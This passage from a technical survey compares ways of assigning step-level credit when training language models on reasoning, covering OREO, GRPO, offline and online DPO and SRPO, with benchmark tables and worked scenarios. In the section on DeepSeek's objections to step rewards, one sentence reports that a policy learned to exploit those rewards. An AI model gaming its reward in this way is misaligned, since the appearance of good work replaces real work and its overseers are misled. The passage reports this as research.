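Wang and colleagues use the Betty example to compare OREO's value network with the credit implied by the policy, which is β times the log-ratio of the tokens in a step. The implied credit was much smaller, which they take as a sign that the policy is worse at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones.

The size of the credit is weak evidence, though. At β = 0.03, the policy could match the network's −0.431 only by making the line about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference does, which one short training run is unlikely to do. The more important test is whether the policy ranks the steps correctly. On the GSM8K example, both kinds of credit preferred the right continuation. On a harder MATH example, only the value network's credit did. This ranking result is better evidence than the size of the credit, but it comes from only one problem.

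Larger comparisons show a smaller gap. Nikulkov trained ImplicitPRM and TCRM on the same mathematics data, and TCRM's explicit scores led ImplicitPRM's implicit scores by only 1.7 points on ProcessBench. Nikulkov also tested both on general preference data by comparing their scores for the first halves of two responses. With Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the implicit scores predicted the better response more often. The two methods were level at 4 billion, and the explicit scores led by 9 points at 14 billion and nearly 11 at 32 billion.

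In these tests, an ordinary reward model, trained to score only complete responses, picked the better half-response between 48 and 60 percent of the time. A separate network therefore needs to be trained on partial solutions to give useful step values. With such training, the results favour explicit values for larger models. But the tests used purpose-built graders, and the comparison could come out differently for policies and critics trained together on offline data.

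### Sound reasoning behind right answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on single steps. Outcome rewards don't show whether a model reached the right answer by valid steps, so the third check is to read a sample of solutions with correct answers from before and after training.

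*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses a rule-based score to rate the reasoning separately from the answer. Of 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6 percent) scored 3 or less, which the paper links to lucky guesses. Because this figure counts only the lowest scores, it is unsurprisingly well below the 16 percent that Yeadon and colleagues found for any false step.

Reading solutions by hand is slow, so most teams will use a language model as the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many judges are too strict, and their false alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate of flawed solutions. If 10 percent of solutions are flawed, a judge that catches 90 percent of those but also flags 20 percent of the sound ones will flag 27 percent of all solutions. The team should first measure the judge's error rates on labelled solutions, then use the same judge before and after training.

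Changes in which problems the model solves can also mislead. Training lets the model solve harder problems, and right answers to problems a model rarely solves are usually flawed more often. Adding these answers can hide an improvement on the older problems. This could partly explain the steady 30 percent in Ding and colleagues' training run, though they read it as a failure to move from unreliable reasoning to real problem-solving. Comparing only problems the model solved both before and after training would separate the two explanations.

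If the value estimates match the outcomes of sampled completions but the reasoning is still unsound, finer credit assignment won't help, because the problem is the reward. In a trial by Ding and colleagues, treating correct answers reached through flawed reasoning as wrong during training improved the 2024 AIME score considerably, although the gains came more slowly at first. A team with stored solutions could relabel them the same way before training.

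### Searching with the value function

A value function that distinguishes good steps from bad should help the trained model choose between them. Wang and colleagues tested this with step-level beam search, which keeps B partial solutions at a time. The model writes B possible next steps for each, the value network scores all B² results, and the search keeps the best B and repeats. At B = 7, the value network scores 49 candidates at each step.

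With OREO's 1.5-billion-parameter model, this search improved accuracy over greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token, by 11.4 percent on GSM8K and 17.9 percent on a 500-problem subset of MATH. These are relative gains, so starting from the model's main results of 77.3 and 52.5 percent, accuracy would reach roughly 86 and 62 percent, though the 52.5 percent was measured on the full MATH test set.

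Beam search can't run in ALFWorld, because the agent doesn't know how an action will change the room until it takes it. Wang and colleagues instead sampled several actions at each turn and took the one with the highest value. The success rate rose quickly with the number of actions sampled and levelled off at about five.

Greedy decoding is an easy baseline for such searches to beat, because it generates only one candidate for the next step while the search generates 49. Part of the gain may come from generating more text. Jia, Fang and colleagues report that, on the same kind of 500-problem subset, a single sample from Llama-3.1-8B was right 44.6 percent of the time, and the most common answer among eight samples was right 56.6 percent of the time. That is a relative gain of 27 percent without a value function. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same vote gained only 3 percent. A fair test of a value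 function compares it with a majority vote that uses as much computation.

Helping to choose a solution is also a different skill from finding the faulty step. The table compares graders that Jia, Fang and colleagues trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives accuracy when the grader picks one of 8, 32 or 64 complete solutions, averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions.

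| Grader | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Majority vote | | 50.2 |

SCAN and MathShepherd are the worst at locating errors but come second and third at choosing solutions. A grader can choose well by recognising a correct final answer, even if it can't locate the wrong step. Beam search tests credit more strictly because it relies on values in the middle of a solution. Judging outcomes and judging steps can also complement each other. In *AgentProcessBench*, filtering attempts by predicted success and then ranking them by step scores improved the choice for every model that generated the attempts.

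Search results reflect only the value network at the end of training. The network may have been much less accurate earlier, when it was already influencing the policy, so a team should also save a few checkpoints during training and compare their values with sampled endings.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest problem visible in the training logs, before any of these checks, is a falling probability of right solutions. Because of gradient entanglement, DPO's loss alone won't show this, so the logs should record the probabilities of right and wrong solutions separately, on problems outside the training set. A small early fall may be harmless, but one that continues is more serious, as the long run by Oh and colleagues showed.

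Values that stay flat along a solution are another sign of misplaced credit. When Jia, Fang and colleagues first trained their grader to judge a solution by its worst step, it soon gave the same trivial value to every partial solution and a meaningful one only at the end. The complete solution was enough to predict the outcome, so training could succeed without making the earlier values useful. An average loss would not reveal this, but plotting the values along a few dozen solutions would, if the model solves those problems about half the time. Flat values are correct for problems that it always or never solves.

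If the reward is 0 or 1, value estimates well above 1 or below 0 are also worth checking. So are sudden jumps in value at headings and other text that contains no reasoning. Large gradients in the policy and a rapid loss of variety in its token choices can indicate noisy credit, though both can have other causes, such as a learning rate that is too high. Wang, Li and colleagues saw smaller gradients and a slower loss of variety with their more accurate critic than with PPO's standard one.

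## Choosing between fixed data and fresh samples

Step-level credit requires a value network or many sampled endings, and a team must also check that the method works. The main alternative is to give every step in a solution the same credit and draw new solutions throughout training, as GRPO does. The better choice depends mostly on the resources needed to generate a new sample.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

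GRPO samples a group of G answers to each question from a recent copy of the policy. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, every token in that answer gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26.

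GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the most weight to a lone right answer to a hard question. Ding and colleagues found that right answers to such questions are especially likely to rest on flawed reasoning. GRPO's reward doesn't distinguish flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, so the flawed answers get the same extra weight.

### Why fresh samples can partly replace step scores

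Among fresh solutions that pass through a given token, the fraction that succeed is, on average, the value of the state after that token. If $b$ is the baseline that training subtracts from the outcome, the average credit for token $a_t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - b \mid s_t, a_t\right] = A(s_t,a_t) + \left(V(s_t) - b\right)$$

The last bracket is the same whichever token the policy picks, so its effect on the update averages to zero. Therefore, apart from GRPO's rescaling, uniform credit with fresh samples moves the policy in the same average direction as perfect step scores would.

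The drawback is noise. If two possible next steps lead to success 55 and 45 percent of the time, separating their estimated success rates by two standard errors takes about 200 solutions through each, the same number as with sampled endings. Online training therefore needs a very large number of samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, trained on 512 solutions per update for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

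Fresh samples also reveal new mistakes. In the problem where Beth shares 96 cookies among 16 people, suppose the stored wrong solutions all divide by 12. Offline training makes that division less likely, but some of the lost probability may go to dividing by 18. No stored solution divides by 18, so the data can't correct this error. In online training, the policy soon generates a solution that divides by 18, which receives negative credit because its answer is wrong.

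### Accuracy and computing time

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how fresh the samples need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics dataset, and varied how often the model that writes the solutions received the latest weights: never in the offline run, every 100 or every 10 updates in the "semi-online" runs, and after every update in the online runs.

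| Training | New weights for the generating model | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

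Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500. Updating the generating model every 100 steps was enough to close the gap. All the trained models used uniform credit, so the difference between the DPO runs comes from the age of the samples or settings that suited some runs better than others. The experiment didn't include a step-level method, so it can't show whether better credit assignment would have helped the offline run catch up.

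Fresh samples also seem to reduce the damage from gradient entanglement. Adding the rejection-sampling loss is a common way to protect correct solutions, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it in online and semi-online DPO. They explain that the probability of correct solutions wasn't falling much without it.

Frequent updates matter more on some tasks than on others. When the same team trained on open-ended requests scored by a reward model, updating every 100 steps was too unstable, but updating every 5 or 10 worked well. Online training can also make the policy's token choices much less varied. This happened in all the online and semi-online mathematics runs, and attempts to prevent it had mixed success.

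Oh and colleagues report a much better result for fixed data. They compared Future Policy Approximation, an offline method that weights stored solutions by a forecast of the policy, with GRPO and a refinement of it, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (the online method that shares the acronym DAPO). On two H200 graphics processors, the offline method brought Qwen3-4B-Base to about 73 percent on MATH-500 in three hours, one for generating eight solutions per problem and two for training. On the same hardware, the online DAPO took about 17 hours to reach a similar score.

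Tuning reduces the offline method's time advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Trying five values of the forecast strength λ would take 11 hours, since each run can reuse the same stored solutions. The online method may need tuning too, and each of its runs would have to generate new solutions. However, the comparison measures the time to reach a particular score, so it doesn't show which method would score higher after a much longer run.

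These two studies are compatible. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, ordinary offline DPO scored 69.35 on MATH-500, about five points below Future Policy Approximation. Offline DPO trailed online DPO by about the same margin in the other study. A better offline loss may therefore recover much of the benefit of fresh samples, though the models and training problems differ too much to be sure. Future Policy Approximation also uses uniform credit, so its speed supports using fixed data but isn't evidence for or against step-level credit.

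The closest comparison between offline step-level credit and GRPO comes from Zhang and colleagues, who describe Direct Value Optimization as competitive with GRPO and more sample-efficient. That efficiency depends on what counts as a sample. In their main experiments, they trained on 240,000 solutions over three rounds, but finding and scoring them took up to 2.4 million tree-search iterations. The total number of generated tokens is therefore a better basis for choosing between the two methods.

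Llama-3-8B did worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the values from search with predictions from a network trained on outcomes. A team that can't sample new endings would have to rely on such a network.

### Renewing the data in rounds

A team can also alternate between the two approaches by training offline, sampling a new dataset from the improved policy, and training again. Wang and colleagues did this for three rounds with OREO on their 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. OREO's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH improved in every round, while rejection sampling had begun to level off by the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that each new policy fails in new ways, and that OREO can learn from those failures, which rejection sampling discards.

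This explanation is plausible, but other methods that use failures could benefit in the same way, with or without step scores. More rounds don't always help. Song and colleagues' agents got worse on ALFWorld after the first round, even though their method learned from failures. The team should therefore test the policy on separate problems after each round and keep the best version.

Rounds are a coarse form of semi-online training. With 128 solutions per update, one pass through 150,000 stored solutions takes about 1,170 updates, over ten times the longest interval in the semi-online runs. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on some slightly stale samples, because its developers generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates.

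A team can keep training on older solutions instead of discarding them. *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces ReVal, which stores past trajectories and combines a Bellman-style signal at each step with the final outcome. The paper reports that ReVal learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores. The faster learning is the more useful result, because the gain on the 2024 AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 2.7 percent, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

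### The case against scoring steps

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 without a value network so that the model would learn by trial and error within a long solution. If one possible next step leads straight to the answer and another contains a mistake, an accurate value function would penalise the mistake. But a model that makes the mistake and recovers practises finding and fixing errors. Judging only the final answer reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that self-correction wouldn't emerge if step rewards controlled the reasoning too closely.

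Value differences do reward recovery, however. Suppose a solution has a 0.7 chance of success. A mistake lowers the chance to 0.4, noticing the mistake raises it to 0.9, and the solution ends correctly. The credits are −0.3 for the mistake, +0.5 for noticing it and +0.1 for finishing. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.7 gives +0.3 to all three steps, so it rewards the mistake and gives less credit for the correction. If the model nearly always recovers from a type of detour, the detour barely lowers the value, so the penalty is small.

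The remaining part of the objection is that if training makes mistakes rare on the training problems, the model has fewer chances to learn how to correct them, which could hurt it on harder problems. The Kimi team offered this as a hypothesis. Setlur and colleagues found evidence against it when they inserted misleading steps into correct solutions and trained a model to copy them, which made the model worse. But those were short solutions with planted errors, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for models that write thousands of tokens and often check their work.

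DeepSeek's objections are more practical. A value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. It must also predict the final reward from a partial answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this gets harder as models learn to revise what they wrote earlier. GRPO replaces the value network with a simple group average of rewards. In a test on MATH with a model that uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95. It nearly matched GRPO at λ = 1, where training relies most on the observed outcome.

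The developers also tried separate models that reward individual steps, but abandoned them early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons they gave: steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, the policy learned to exploit the step rewards, and the reward model had to be retrained to stay up to date. They gave up on tree search partly because the value model that guides it was hard to train.

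Some of these problems are less serious with fixed data. To exploit a reward model, a policy has to keep generating new text until it finds steps the model overrates. An offline policy can't do this during training, although it can still learn from stored steps that a critic overrates. Using value differences as credit, instead of rewarding every step that looks good, also removes the incentive to add steps.

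DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that step-level methods are difficult to run at scale, but others have since made critics and tree search work. Liu and colleagues trained their critic separately from the policy to avoid the instability of training both together, and their method also improved models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues' critic-based method, described earlier, beat a modern version of GRPO on models of up to 397 billion parameters. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during online training and calculates credit from the values in the tree. When the search finds no correct solution, training uses the incorrect solution the model was most confident in, which raised the average score by 0.86 points over choosing one at random.

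### Returning to the faulty step

Online training can also assign step-level credit without a value network by going back to a chosen point and trying again. In his survey, Zhang proves that comparing outcomes after two alternative actions gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in their expected outcomes, if both start from the same restored state and everything afterwards follows the same rules. Mathematics nearly meets these conditions.

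Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use this idea in Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO). The model writes its solution as a series of separate thoughts. When a solution fails, the same model reads it back and picks the first wrong thought. Training then does the following:

1. It keeps the thoughts before the chosen one and samples four new endings from there.
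2. It scores each ending relative to the other three, using GRPO's formula.
3. It updates only the new tokens, so the shared opening gets neither credit nor blame.

The rest of the training data consists of four ordinary solutions per problem. Unlike Yang and colleagues' approach, the method needs no reference solution.

The accompanying theorem shows how much a perfect choice of reset point could help. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen point in the policy's solutions offers a clearly better next action. Resetting only to such points multiplies the number of samples needed by p². If p is 0.1, resetting this way needs a hundredth of the samples, and the guaranteed improvement from one update is five times as large. The theorem covers a single update and assumes that the algorithm can recognise these points without error.

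In practice, the model often picks the wrong point. Samanta and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model's choices on programming problems with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the 7-billion-parameter model's choices came at or before the first error that Claude identified. The rest came after it, which left the error in the shared opening. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases when the choice came at or before the error, and in 16.3 percent when it came after.

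In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems, SRPO scored highest on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen and six of ten with OLMo. Every method used about eight solutions per problem, and training was repeated with three random seeds. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: random resets | Qwen: SRPO | OLMo: GRPO | OLMo: random resets | OLMo: SRPO |
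|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| Materials science | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| Physics | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

These large gains are on subjects outside the training data. On olympiad problems like those it trained on, Qwen scored 26.0 before training, 25.5 with SRPO and 25.0 with GRPO. The gains are therefore hard to credit to better judgement of mathematical steps. Resetting to random points also produced most of the improvement with Qwen. With OLMo, random resets did much worse than SRPO on all three benchmarks in the table, so the choice of point seems to matter more for that model.

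The programming results support the method more clearly. On 383 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as GRPO and ended with a higher pass rate, while random resets did about as well as GRPO. Training and evaluation used the same problems with different test cases, so the results don't show that SRPO performs better on new problems.

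### Three situations

Suppose a team has two H200 processors, a 4-billion-parameter model, and mathematics problems with an automatic answer checker. Sampling takes little compute here, so the team should try uniform credit before step scores. It can generate eight solutions per problem and train offline with uniform credit and Future Policy Approximation, which takes an afternoon. If accuracy matters more than computing time, the next step is GRPO or semi-online DPO, with the generating model's weights refreshed every 10 to 100 updates. Step-level credit becomes worth testing if accuracy stalls and the solutions are long. Resets are then convenient because they need no value network and returning to an earlier point in a solution takes no extra compute.

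Suppose a company has logs of 3,000 attempts by its web agent to fill in orders, half of them failures, and each new attempt costs $3 and might place a real order. A single pass of GRPO with eight attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $12,000, and training usually needs many passes. The company also can't use resets, because it can't return a live website to an earlier state. Uniform credit also works less well over long attempts. Zhang cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

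Offline step-level training makes the most sense here. The company should first run rejection sampling as a baseline, then try OREO with each turn as one action, or a Q-function like the one in Digi-Q if the website's responses are unpredictable. It should set aside a few hundred logged attempts to check whether the predicted values match the outcomes. If nearly all the logged attempts succeeded, the company could learn little from them about which actions cause failure, and imitation would be the sensible choice.

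The third team has ten stored solutions to each of 5,000 mathematics problems and can generate 20,000 new ones. Fresh rounds of OREO would make better use of these than scoring individual steps. Scoring one step takes 40 samples, 20 endings from before the step and 20 from after it, so the 20,000 would cover only about 500 steps, or somewhat more because endings are shorter than full solutions.

If 2,000 of the problems have both successes and failures among their stored solutions, the team can concentrate on those. It trains on the stored data, samples four new solutions to each of them, and trains again. Repeating the sampling and training once more brings the total to 16,000 new solutions. After the first round, the team can use the remaining 4,000 samples to test the value network, sampling 20 endings from each of five points in 40 solutions to problems outside the training set. If the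 network doesn't identify which steps raise the chance of success, the team should switch to uniform credit for the later rounds and still use the fresh solutions.
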